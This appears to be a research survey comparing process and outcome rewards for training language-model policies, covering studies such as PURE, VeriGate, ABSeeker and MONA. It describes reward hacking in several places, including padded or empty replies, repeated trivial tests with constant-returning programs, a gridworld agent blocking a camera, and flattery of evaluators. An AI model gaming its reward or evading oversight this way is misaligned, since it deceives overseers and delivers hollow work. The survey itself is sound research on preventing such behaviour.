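Summed scores can also teach a policy to stop before the hard part. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained a process reward model on a large set of solutions in which people had marked each step right or wrong. They then used its scores to train three Qwen language models on mathematics. One attempt from training, at a problem about rotating a complex number, shows what happened. The first three steps plan the work and the other six try to carry it out:

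| Step | Score | Credit by summing | Credit by worst remaining step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4 (solving) | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5 (solving) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 (solving) | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 (solving) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8 (solving) | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9 (solving) | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

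When the learner sums the scores, a step's credit is the total from that step to the end. Training on this attempt makes all the planning steps more likely and all the solving steps less likely, including the two with high scores. Stopping after step 3 would have earned 2.71 points, more than the 2.54 for the whole attempt. A correct solution would have earned more, but a policy that often makes mistakes once it starts calculating earns more by stopping after the plan.

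PURE, Cheng and colleagues' method, values a solution by its worst step. Every step up to and including the worst one is credited with the worst step's score, and later steps get no credit. In practice, PURE multiplies each score r by a weight proportional to e^(−r/T) and then sums as usual. At T = 0.1, the setting used in training, step 7 would receive 82 per cent of the weight in this attempt. Padding a solution with extra steps no longer raises its value, because an extra step can't raise the minimum score.

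The difference in training was large. With summing, performance collapsed at step 25, even when the reward also included correct final answers for some of the problems. By step 80 the average score on five mathematics tests was about 30 per cent, well below the starting model's 39.5. With the worst-step rule, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps and gave these averages:

| Starting model | Before training | Step scores only | Final answers only | Step scores, plus answers for a tenth of the problems |
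|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

The paper's best result, 53.3 per cent, depends heavily on one test, AMC23, where the combined version scored 82.5 per cent and the other two trained versions scored 60. On the other four tests, the three versions' averages are within a point of each other. The combined version's lead on the other two starting models is spread more evenly across the tests. All the results come from the best checkpoint saved during training, so any method that later collapses looks better than it should.

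Training on step scores alone did go wrong later. By about training step 270, the policy had begun answering mathematics problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The process reward model reads from left to right, so it scores such a step highly even though no solution follows. The worst-step rule rewards these answers because a single harmless step has a high minimum score, while every real attempt risks a low one. Although the rule removed the incentive to write too much, it left an incentive to write too little. It also seems likely to penalise a solution that makes a mistake and then corrects it, because the mistake remains the worst step.

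Adding final answers for a tenth of the problems prevented the empty replies but not repetition. In a run that gave the step scores double weight, the policy learned to write long, highly repetitive responses that still ended in the right answer, so the answer checker marked them correct. Training collapsed within five updates.

### Progress measured by a second policy

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rewarding Progress* that a step's reward should measure how much the step changes the chance of success. When they rewarded the chance of success itself, their model learned to begin every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". This step scored well because a solvable problem is still solvable after rephrasing. Rewarding the change would have given it about zero, since rephrasing makes no progress.

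The chance of success depends on who will finish the solution. Setlur and colleagues use a second policy for this, which they call the prover. The credit for a step is then

the policy's own chance of success after the step + α × the change in the prover's chance

where α sets the weight of the progress reward. Using the policy as its own prover would add nothing. Ordinary training on outcomes already credits a step with how far it improves the policy's own chances, because it compares results with what the policy usually achieves from the same point.

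A good prover is neither too weak nor too strong. A very weak one fails after every step and a very strong one succeeds after every step, so for both of them the change is close to zero. Suppose the policy succeeds 10 per cent of the time after one step and 20 per cent after another. A prover that gets K tries from the policy, and needs only one to succeed, has a chance of 1 − (1 − p)^K:

| Prover | After the worse step | After the better step | Gap |
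|---|---|---|---|
| 1 try | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| 4 tries | 34% | 59% | 25 points |
| 32 tries | 97% | 99.9% | 3 points |

In the researchers' tests, four tries worked best when the scores guided a search through possible solutions. For reinforcement learning, they trained Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and the best prover for both was the 2-billion model before reinforcement learning. The policies it was helping to train soon became stronger than it was. Training with progress rewards reached an accuracy more than 7 points higher than training with an outcome reward model, and needed about a sixth as much training to match it.

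The choice of prover affects the speed of learning more than its final target. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that summing the advantages of any prover, however poor, leaves the best policy unchanged, but that using the chance of success as the reward can lead to a worse policy. If the scorer only approximates the advantage, their upper bound on the loss grows with the number of steps and with the square root of the scorer's average squared error, so small errors can add up over a long task.

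### Paying for progress once

Long tasks give a cleaner test, because a program can check how much of the task an agent has completed. In *ViStep-RL*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to answer questions about a series of images by using tools and saving what they found. Each task is a graph of subgoals, some of which depend on others. Progress is the share of subgoals completed with valid evidence. During training, it also includes some credit for retrieving the right records.

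ViStep-RL rewards the change in progress after each action. The researchers compared this with rewarding total progress so far at every step. In a task with five subgoals and 20 actions, a subgoal completed at the third action earns 0.2 points under the first scheme and 3.6 under the second, which adds 0.2 points at each of the 18 steps from the third to the last.

The policies in this comparison all started from the same model, with 3 billion parameters, and had the same training budget. They completed these shares of tasks, counting only those with every subgoal met:

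| Training reward | 500 test tasks | 200 held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Change in progress | 25.8% | 15.5% |
| Progress so far, at every step | 22.6% | 12.0% |
| No reward for progress | 23.8% | 12.5% |

On the 500 tasks, rewarding the change in progress had an advantage of 3.2 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.0 to 5.6. The held-out result also favoured this method, but only by 31 completed tasks to 24. Rewarding accumulated progress did slightly worse than not rewarding progress at all, though the difference could be due to chance.

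Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to rewarding the same subgoals repeatedly. This could do harm even without summing rewards over many steps, because their training rule weights each action mainly by its own reward. If an agent makes early progress and then does something useless, the useless action gets a positive weight when the reward is progress so far, but no weight when the reward is the change in progress. Chen and colleagues don't report whether the agents actually wasted more actions.

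Hu and colleagues made a similar comparison with a 9-billion-parameter agent that works on computing and mathematics tasks in a terminal. After every turn, a program compares the agent's files with a hidden correct solution. Rewarding the change in progress at γ = 1 and rewarding the current level of progress at γ = 0 gave the same average score on a single try, 0.29. When the best of five tries was counted, agents rewarded for the change scored 0.40 and those rewarded for the level scored 0.35. Agents rewarded for the level also produced longer runs and more often reached their text limit before submitting anything. The comparison changed the reward and the discount factor together, so it can't separate their effects.

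Progress differs from the chance of success in one important way, which is that a failed attempt can end with a lot of it. Standard shaping deals with this by setting the potential of every final state to zero, a condition that *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states for tasks that end. All the credit for progress is then paid back at the end. Hu and colleagues deliberately leave it in place, so that failed attempts which got further still earn more:

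total reward = 1 if the task passes + 0.25 × final progress

A passing attempt earns 1.25 and a failing one at most 0.25, so no single failure can outscore a success. But a bold approach that passes one time in ten and otherwise achieves nothing earns 0.125 on average, while a cautious one that always completes 80 per cent of the work and never passes earns 0.20. The telescoped reward can therefore still favour reliable partial work on tasks that a policy rarely solves. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) accepts a similar risk for agents that use websites, arguing that exact shaping is rarely practical there and that frequent feedback matters more than the guarantee it would provide.

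### Which failures come from short-sightedness?

If the failure would remain even with a scorer that estimated the same quantity perfectly, better labels or a larger reward model won't fix it.

| Failure | Would perfect scores of the same kind remove it? | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Restating correct lines | No | Summing correctness or chances |
| Planning without solving | No | Summing correctness |
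| Opening with "rephrase the problem" | No | Rewarding the chance instead of the change |
| Steps of one word or an emoji | Only if they scored zero or less | Summing, helped by scorer error |
| "Thank you" or an empty reply | Yes | Scorer error |
| Repetitive text with the right answer | No, if only the answer counts | An outcome score that ignores the text |
| A valid step into a dead end | No | A short-sighted scorer |

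Only the last row describes evaluator myopia. A scorer that checks correctness gives full marks to a valid line of algebra that makes the problem harder, and low marks to a false start that reveals the right method. Setlur and colleagues object to scoring correctness for this reason, since a model may need trivial or even wrong steps to reach an answer. The marks leave out information about later steps, and no way of adding them up can recover it.

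A scorer that estimates the chance of success looks ahead to the end of the attempt, but summing its scores still rewards padding, so padding is poor evidence that a scorer is short-sighted. Learner myopia doesn't explain padding either, because padding raises an earlier step's credit only if the learner counts later scores. At γ = 0, a learner that compared every possible next step from the same point would choose the same one whether it scored them by the chance of success or by the change in that chance. In practice, it compares steps from different points, so scoring by the chance itself can rank a useless step from a promising position above a useful step from a poor one.

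Rewarding each step for the change in the expected outcome fixes the problem with adding up step scores, but the reward still covers no more time than the outcome score does. Suppose a chatbot discusses a user's debt over five turns, and the outcome score is the user's rating at the end. A perfect scorer of progress would credit each turn with how much it raised the chance of a good rating. If a reassuring second turn raises that chance from 0.5 to 0.8, it earns 0.3 points, regardless of what happens to the debt.

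## Do process or outcome rewards give better results on multi-step tasks?

Neither is better on every task. Outcome rewards work well when a program can check the answer and the policy already succeeds some of the time. Process rewards can do better on very hard or very long tasks, but the policy may learn to exploit them. Some of the best results therefore come from using process rewards for only part of training.

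### The first comparisons

The first thorough comparison, by Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. One version of a 70-billion-parameter model learned to imitate complete human solutions, which is a simple kind of process feedback. Another learned from those of its own attempts that reached the right answer. In the test, each version wrote 96 solutions to every problem and gave the most common answer:

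| Training | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own attempts with the right answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |

Process and outcome training produced almost equally good final answers, although outcome labels took one to four tokens per question and full solutions took hundreds. Outcome training left more faulty reasoning. One solution with the right answer included the claim that there are "2 days in a day". The size of the difference in faulty reasoning is uncertain because the human raters often disagreed. When only faults that both raters saw are counted, the rates are 4.8 per cent for process training and 7.9 per cent for outcome training.

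Imitation involves no reward, so a later part of the study is more relevant. Starting from the imitation model, Uesato and colleagues trained one policy with a process reward model and another with an outcome reward model. The process-trained policy gave wrong final answers to 12.9 per cent of problems and had a 3.8 per cent rate of faulty reasoning, compared with 12.7 and 3.4 per cent for the outcome-trained policy. When each policy wrote only one solution, the process-trained policy did slightly worse, with 34.4 per cent wrong against 31.2. But its reward model had learned from only 1,560 labelled solutions, far fewer than the outcome reward model.

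The outcome reward model had apparently learned to check steps. Its scores agreed with human labels of the steps 85 per cent of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77 per cent. A wrong step in arithmetic usually leads to a wrong answer, so spotting errors is a good way to predict the outcome. Uesato and colleagues expect the two kinds of feedback to differ more in other fields. A chatbot that manipulates its users, for example, may get better ratings from them.

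### Choosing between finished solutions

The best-known result in favour of process feedback comes from OpenAI. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained a process reward model on human labels for about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to competition-style problems. They tested it by having it choose the best of many solutions written by a fixed model. It scored each solution by the probability that every step was correct. Choosing from 1,860 solutions per problem, it picked a correct one 78.2 per cent of the time. On 234 questions from recent exams, with 100 solutions each, it was right 72.9 per cent of the time, compared with 63.8 per cent for an outcome reward model and 61.3 per cent for choosing the most common answer.

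The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller comparison in which only the type of label differed. To save money, they used the large process reward model to label the solutions. Step labels gave better results at every amount of data they tested. The researchers think Uesato and colleagues found no such advantage because they had too few step labels.

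But Lightman and colleagues did not train a policy on these scores. Choosing between finished solutions is an easier test, because training can lead a policy to write text unlike anything the reward model has seen. In the experiment by Gao, Xu and colleagues, for example, the policy wrote solutions full of empty steps.

Lightman and colleagues saw something similar while collecting their data. At first, their labellers built solutions one step at a time, continuing from a step they had approved. These solutions often got stuck in endless sequences of reasonable steps that made hardly any progress. When the reward model chose between finished solutions, which had already reached an answer, however slowly, counting such steps as good rather than bad made little difference (78.2 per cent correct against 77.4 per cent).

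### Why DeepSeek used outcome rewards

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its report on a model trained to reason at length before answering. An early version, R1-Zero, was trained entirely on fixed rules that checked its final answers and their format. DeepSeek had tried process reward models early in the project and given them up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's decisions from DeepSeek's report, lists the reasons:

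- It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.
- A learned step scorer "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes extra work.

The last reason also applies to learned outcome scorers, which DeepSeek avoided too when training R1-Zero. So its choice of outcome rewards over step rewards was partly a choice of fixed rules over learned scorers. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek added learned rewards for helpfulness and safety only in the final stage, when the model could already reason well. Even then, DeepSeek found that the policy could exploit the helpfulness reward model and get worse at complex reasoning.

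These practical problems don't show how a reliable step score would have compared. Where a program can check the steps, most of them disappear.

### Partial credit for checkable steps

The head-to-head studies below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1. For each problem, the policy makes several attempts, and GRPO credits each attempt with

(its score − the group's average score) / the group's standard deviation

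With outcome rewards, every token in an attempt gets this same credit.

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, used it to train a small model, with half a billion parameters, on GSM8K. Their process reward was the share of steps in a solution that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a deduction if the solution had over 1.5 times as many steps as the reference. They also tried three mixtures:

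| Weight on steps | Weight on final answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 63.7% |
| 90% | 10% | 61.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 90% | 49.3% |
| 0% | 100% | 53.8% |

Training with the process reward gave results ten points higher than training with the outcome reward. However, GRPO applied a single score to all the steps in a solution, so the policy got no information about which step was wrong. The gain probably came from partial credit. If five attempts all end in a wrong answer, they get the same outcome reward but can still be ranked by their share of correct steps.

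The process reward didn't improve the reasoning itself. On a sample of 45 questions, Palandye and colleagues judged 22 per cent of the process-trained model's solutions to be logically sound, compared with 40 per cent for the outcome-trained model and 60 per cent for the model trained on the 90–10 mixture. These figures, from their table, contradict their abstract, which claims that the process reward did improve reasoning. The process-trained model also had a smaller share of matching steps than the outcome-trained one, 64 per cent against 77, which is odd because it had been trained to increase this share. The sample is small, and the paper gives only one accuracy for each setting, so the dip at 10 per cent may well be chance.

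### When every attempt fails

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) measured how often outcome rewards leave GRPO with nothing to learn from. A 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt at 45.6 per cent of the problems in a standard mathematics set before training, and still failed every attempt at 39.9 per cent after one pass through the data.

VeriGate uses step scores only for these problems. Whenever some attempts succeed and others fail, it trains on the final answers alone. The paper's results on six mathematics tests have these averages:

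| Training reward for the 1.5-billion-parameter model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Final answers only | 24.8% |
| Product of the step scores only | 10.0% |
| Step scores only, each step also credited with later scores | 21.7% |
| VeriGate, each step credited only with its own score | 25.3% |
| VeriGate, each step also credited with later scores | 27.8% |

Step scores helped when they filled gaps left by final-answer rewards, but did harm when they replaced those rewards. The VeriGate paper reports an average relative gain of about 20 per cent, which is equivalent to 3.0 percentage points. About two-thirds of that gain comes from one test, where accuracy rose from 15.1 to 27.7 per cent. A refined version of GRPO that uses only final answers averaged 26.6 per cent. For a model with 7 billion parameters, VeriGate's advantage over ordinary GRPO was 1.6 points.

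Agrawal and colleagues also tested whether the policies had learned to get high scores from only one particular step scorer. The policy trained on the product of the step scores averaged 0.51 with the scorer used in training but only 0.03 with a different one. VeriGate's policy averaged 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. The step scorer was also least reliable on hard competition problems, where it gave many correct solutions low scores. Training depends most on the scorer for these problems, because all attempts are most likely to fail on them.

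### A process score that rose while results fell

Film editing takes many more steps than a word problem and has no single right answer. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model to edit film trailers. It had to choose shots, put them in order, cut them to length, or add sound and transitions to a rough version. After outcome-only training, the last task, called Fine Cut, took over 60 turns on average, while the others took 30 to 40.

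The outcome score measured the quality of the finished work, by comparison with the real trailer, by an AI judge's marks, or by both. For the process reward, a different AI model scored every turn. Zhao and colleagues either kept this reward at a constant weight for all 50 updates, or kept it until update 20 and then reduced it to zero by update 30:

| Training reward | Average score on the three shorter tasks | Score on Fine Cut | Runs cut off before finishing |
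|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.388 | 0.152 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.559 | 0.201 | 0.3% |
| Outcome + constant process reward | About 0.41 | 0.239 | 44.1% |
| Outcome + fading process reward | 0.568 | 0.293 | 6.2% |

With the constant process reward, the process score kept rising after update 30 while the outcome score fell. By the end, the agent was making 166 tool calls per run, compared with 52 after outcome-only training, and often hit its time or text limit before delivering anything. This looks like a result of evaluator myopia, since a judge that scores one turn can score inspecting another frame as sensible but can't detect that the agent will never finish. The researchers would have had to show the judge how each run ended to confirm this.

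Fading out the process reward avoided most of the damage. On the three shorter tasks, it gave practically the same result as outcome rewards alone. On Fine Cut, it raised the score by 0.141 over the starting model, compared with 0.050 for outcome-only training. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because Fine Cut runs mix good and bad turns. An outcome reward gives every turn in a run the same credit, so it is least informative when the turns vary most in quality. In the starting model's runs, the process judge rated 17 per cent of Fine Cut turns as good and 36 per cent as bad, whereas on the other tasks good turns far outnumbered bad ones.

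There are two reasons for caution. Zhao and colleagues chose when to fade out the process reward after seeing the constant version fail, and they repeated the evaluation four times but apparently not the training. Fine Cut is also the only task whose outcome score came entirely from an AI judge. That judge and the process judge were different versions of Google's Gemini, so they may share biases. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of research on long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) warn that an agent can appear to improve if its training and test scores share the same bias.

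### Step-level credit in a long search

Web search allows a more objective test, because the answer can be checked and much of the evidence leading to it can be found in advance. Lu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ABSeeker*, trained a 4-billion-parameter agent on questions that can take up to 200 turns of searching and reading. Another language model first worked backwards from each verified answer to find the facts that lead to it. It then scored every step of the agent's attempts, starting from 1 point:

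- +0.8 for finding or verifying one of these facts
- +0.4 for ruling out a wrong candidate
- −0.8 for dismissing a correct fact
- +1 for submitting the right answer and −1 for a wrong one

The score for a step could not go below 0 or above 2. Starting from the same model, Lu and colleagues then compared GRPO on these step scores with GRPO on outcomes alone:

| Test | Outcome reward | Step scores |
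|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (hard web searches) | 33.5% | 37.3% |
| BrowseComp-ZH (in Chinese) | 36.3% | 39.1% |
| xbench, May 2025 | 75.0% | 77.0% |
| xbench, October 2025 | 41.0% | 46.0% |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 77.7% | 81.6% |

The step scores gave better results on all five tests, although the agent was trained only on questions like those in BrowseComp. Unlike the film-editing agent, it benefited from longer runs, probably because an ordinary search step earned only the basic 1 point and a higher score required evidence that led to the answer. But the agent could earn 0.8 points again for verifying a fact it already knew, so longer training might reveal the same kind of repetition.

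This evaluator knew the right answer and the route to it, so it was far from short-sighted. A person supervising a real search wouldn't have that knowledge. The method therefore suits training questions with known answers, but can't be applied unchanged to open-ended research.

### Right answers reached by wrong methods

An outcome reward credits every step in a successful attempt, including the mistakes, and discourages every step in a failed one, including the useful steps. In the attempts that Lu and colleagues collected for an earlier stage of training, about 4 per cent of the steps in successful searches scored below the neutral score of 1 point, and nearly 10 per cent of the steps in failed searches scored above it.

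A model can also reach the right answer by an entirely wrong method. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) asked 11 language models hard questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and looked for right answers that the models had guessed or found by trial and error instead of deriving them. One problem gave the 32-digit product of six consecutive primes and asked for the primes. The model took the sixth root, tested the odd numbers nearby and found the right six without the number theory the problem was meant to test. Depending on the model, such shortcuts produced between 8.2 and 44.1 per cent of correct answers. Among all solutions, right or wrong, shortcuts appeared in 2.2 per cent of those to easy problems and 37.4 per cent of those to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test written by experts.

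AI judges identified the shortcuts, but when checked against human experts' judgments, they wrongly flagged 17 per cent of legitimate solutions and missed 39 per cent of shortcuts. Ren and colleagues regard their figures for shortcuts as lower bounds, but at these error rates the judges would overcount shortcuts whenever fewer than about 30 per cent of a model's solutions used them.

The study tested finished models and didn't compare training methods, so it also doesn't show that outcome rewards cause shortcuts. Successive versions of GPT and Gemini used fewer shortcuts, but the newest of the four Claude Opus versions used more than the one before. Uesato and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on training. When they trained the imitation model further on final answers, its rate of faulty reasoning rose only from 11.4 to 12.1 per cent, which could be chance.

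How much a shortcut matters depends on what the answer is for. Someone who only needs the six primes can multiply them to check that they're right. A student who wants to learn how to find them needs a valid method, and an outcome reward doesn't encourage one.

### Do outcome rewards need more data?

Jia and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, learning from outcome rewards doesn't take vastly more attempts than learning from step scores, because a learner can work out the value of each step from the total rewards.

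Suppose a task has two steps, and doing the first carefully is worth 0.4 points and the second 0.6. An attempt then scores 0, 0.4, 0.6 or 1, depending on which steps the policy did carefully. The learner can work out the value of each step by comparing these totals, even though nobody scored the steps separately.

With N attempts of H steps each, the error in the estimated return of a new policy is, up to a constant, at most

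H^(3/2) × √(C × log(number of possible reward functions) / N)

where C measures how well the data cover what the new policy does. If the new policy takes some action in some state twice as often as the policy that produced the data, and no action is more over-represented than that, C is 2. A simpler analysis would compare how often the two policies produce the same complete attempt. For example, if the old policy chooses at random between two actions at each of 20 steps and the new one always chooses the first, the new policy produces that exact sequence about a million times as often. The proof replaces this million with a 2, provided the state doesn't record the earlier choices.

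For a language model, the state is usually all the text so far, which does record them. C can then be as large as the ratio for complete attempts. But the standard guarantees for process feedback also depend on C, so a large C doesn't give process feedback an advantage.

The result allows large practical differences. At the same C, a task with ten times as many steps needs 1,000 times as many attempts to keep the same guarantee. GRPO with an outcome reward doesn't estimate the value of each step, so the gains in ABSeeker don't contradict the theorem. Jia and colleagues suggest that any gap between the two kinds of feedback probably comes from the algorithms.

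The theorem also assumes that the outcome score is the sum of the step rewards that process feedback would reveal, so it doesn't apply to process feedback that rewards something else, such as a sound method.

### Which signal suits which task?

If a program can check the whole result and the policy sometimes succeeds, outcome rewards are the safer choice. They take few resources to compute, and a policy can't raise its score by padding its work. Uesato and colleagues similarly recommend outcome feedback when there is a reliable and complete measure of success.

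If nearly every attempt fails, step scores can get learning started. The VeriGate and film-editing results suggest relying on the outcome reward once attempts begin to succeed. A mixture of good and bad steps is a stronger reason to use step scores than length alone. Step scores work best when they measure verified progress, as in ABSeeker and the ViStep-RL subgoal experiment. If the method matters in itself, as in teaching, the reward has to cover the steps even when the final answers are good.

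None of these experiments changed only how far ahead the evaluator looked. Uesato and colleagues came close by training policies with process and outcome reward models, but they also changed the learner's horizon. Their process-trained policy learned from the best of 96 possible next steps, with each step treated as a complete episode, while their outcome-trained policy learned from the best of 96 complete solutions. Palandye and colleagues changed how much credit a partly correct solution received. In the film-editing and search studies, the step evaluators also had different information from the outcome evaluators. VeriGate's last two rows isolate the learner's horizon, not the evaluator's, because both use the same step scorer.

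Whether evaluators score steps or outcomes also doesn't determine how far ahead they look. The raters who labelled steps for Uesato and colleagues could see the reference solution, and they had to mark even a true step as a mistake if it had to be undone to reach the right answer. The user's final rating in the earlier debt conversation was an outcome score, but it did not depend on what happened to the debt.

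## When does it help to keep the learner short-sighted and the evaluator far-sighted?

A short-sighted learner helps when early actions can corrupt later scores, and when the evaluator judges single actions more reliably than long strategies. Actions get no credit for later scores, so training doesn't reward the policy for using early actions to raise them. The drawback is that the evaluator has to supply all the foresight.

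TAMER was an early learner of this kind. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) discussed such myopic agents in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* as one possible route to safer AI. They expected these agents to have fewer harmful incentives than agents that plan ahead. Their main reservation was that the user has to work out which actions will lead to good results, which is often harder than recognising a good result and tends to keep the agent from doing much better than the user could.

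### Adding a forecast to the immediate reward

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the idea into a training method that also works for language models. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At each step, the two kinds of training favour the action with the highest value of these sums:

- ordinary reinforcement learning: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …
- MONA: r₀ + approval

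Here r₀ is the immediate reward, and approval is the evaluator's forecast of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The evaluator has to make this forecast without seeing what the action leads to.

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high score in a way its designers don't want by combining steps that wouldn't achieve this alone. For example, a policy might first disable a sensor and later collect points that it couldn't have earned with the sensor working. Ordinary training credits the first step with those points. MONA credits it only with its immediate reward and the evaluator's approval, so the evaluator doesn't have to detect the plan as long as it sees no reason to approve of the first step.

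Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA gives a policy an incentive to influence the current state, reward and approval, but not later states or rewards. The policy can therefore still gain by misleading the evaluator about the present action. For example, MONA doesn't prevent flattery, because a policy can flatter the evaluator within a single reply.

This arrangement reverses the problem of the short-sighted evaluator by relying on the evaluator to look ahead. In the earlier example of the reassurance and the repayment plan, the policy learns to give the plan only if the evaluator foresees its benefit. Scoring the benefit when it arrives could correct a far-sighted learner, but MONA rules out that correction, so the policy learns any short-sightedness in the evaluator's approval.

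The loss from inaccurate forecasts can be large. MONA has the same form as heuristic-guided reinforcement learning at λ = 0, where the learner considers only the next reward and an estimate of later rewards. If the estimate is wrong by at most ε, the earlier bound on the loss becomes ε/(1 − γ)², or 10,000ε at γ = 0.99. With rewards between 0 and 1, a policy can earn at most 100 points, so the bound is useful only if every forecast is off by less than 0.01 points.

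### Tests that are easy to pass

In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A frozen copy of the model scored each test on whether it had a valid input and the correct expected output, but not on whether the tests covered the problem. The program's score was the share of these tests it passed, minus 0.002 points per character.

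Gemini was already good at such problems, which left little for training to improve. Farquhar and colleagues therefore told it in the prompt that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution. They trained on 649 problems, kept 500 for evaluation, and ran each method ten times. Both methods used the same scores and differed only in that ordinary training credited the tests with the program's later score and MONA didn't.

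An invented example shows what this changes. Suppose both sets of tests below are valid and correct, so they earn the same score in the first step:

| Tests | Program | Share passed | Length penalty | Program's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten varied ones | A real attempt, 250 characters | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| The same easy one ten times | A fixed answer, 40 characters | 1.0 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

Ordinary training gives the repeated test 0.72 points more credit than the varied ones. MONA gives both sets the same credit.

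After about 500 training steps, the policy trained in the ordinary way was hacking the reward. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, along with a program that returned its input unchanged. Later it settled on programs that returned a constant. The MONA policy sorted the list. It scored lower in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

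Since the feedback was identical, the learner's horizon must account for the difference. The experiment is less informative about far-sighted approval, because the evaluator ignored coverage and so did not reward the MONA policy for writing varied tests either. The variety probably carried over from the starting model. A starting model that usually repeated one easy test might have kept doing so under MONA.

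A policy can also cheat in the second step alone, by writing a program that recognises each test and returns the expected output. MONA doesn't discourage this, but the length penalty does. If each special case took 40 characters, the penalty for ten of them would be 0.8 points.

### Blocking the camera

The second experiment allowed longer plans. A four-by-four grid contained two boxes and a hole, and a camera watched the hole. The designers wanted the agent to push one box in, after which the camera would end the episode. Each box in the hole earned 1 point, each move subtracted 0.01, and an episode could last 50 moves. An agent could earn more by first blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both boxes into the hole.

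Suppose the intended route takes five moves and the hack takes 15. The total rewards are 0.95 and 1.85, so an agent that plans far enough ahead will block the camera. Farquhar and colleagues based MONA's approval of each move on the value that a policy that pushes in only one box could still earn from the next position. A first move towards the hole leaves that policy with four moves to go, so the move scores −0.01 + 0.96 = 0.95. If the first move of the hack leaves the policy with six moves to go, that move scores only −0.01 + 0.94 = 0.93.

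With accurate approval, an agent with a horizon of one step did what the designers wanted. As the researchers lengthened the horizon, the agent blocked the camera from more starting positions. They also added random errors to the approval. Even small errors could hide the 0.02-point gap in the example, and agents with noisy approval needed a longer horizon to solve the task reliably. Even with large errors, some horizons were long enough for good performance and short enough to avoid the hack. Without any approval, the agent also needed a longer horizon, but it hacked less than with very noisy approval.

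Another test started from a policy that always blocked the camera. MONA removed this behavior in about as many training steps as it needed to teach the task from scratch. This shows that MONA does not work here only by keeping the policy from ever trying the hack. In this task, the approval score was lower for the first step of the hack than for the intended move, whereas in the programming task it was the same for good and bad tests.

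A short horizon doesn't guarantee that an agent won't hack its reward. If the first steps of a hack happen to look good on their own, the agent may take them without planning the rest, and then find that the rest is within its horizon. A longer horizon doesn't always earn more reward, either. In one small example constructed by the researchers, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points, while one that looks two steps ahead loses 91.

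### Approval based on results

MONA's protection depends on how the evaluator forms its approval. Farquhar and colleagues describe six methods, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| Basis for approval | Multi-step hacks that it can still reward |
|---|---|
| A forecast that assumes the evaluator will finish the task | Very few, but it also rejects good plans the evaluator couldn't carry out |
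| A forecast that assumes the policy will finish the task | Few, since the evaluator must see why the action helps |
| A forecast by a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Hacks that the predictor foresees and the evaluator doesn't recognise |
| The result when the evaluator finishes the task in a simulator | Hacks that the evaluator completes unwittingly |
| The result when the policy finishes the task in a simulator | Any that work in the simulator |
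| The real result | All of them, as in ordinary training |

The programming task shows why it is risky to base approval on results. Suppose a frozen model finishes each attempt and the resulting score becomes the approval for the tests. An easy test repeated ten times would earn high approval because it leads to a program that passes, which restores the incentive that MONA removed. In the third experiment, on loan decisions, MONA avoided the hack that ordinary training learned, but hacking returned when approval depended on how a frozen model finished the task.

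Hindsight simulation, which improved the chatbots in the simulated shop, also bases its ratings on simulated results. Farquhar and colleagues accept that it addresses single-step hacks, but warn that it can encourage multi-step ones. A developer therefore has to judge which is more likely, the evaluator forecasting badly or the policy learning to manipulate the results.

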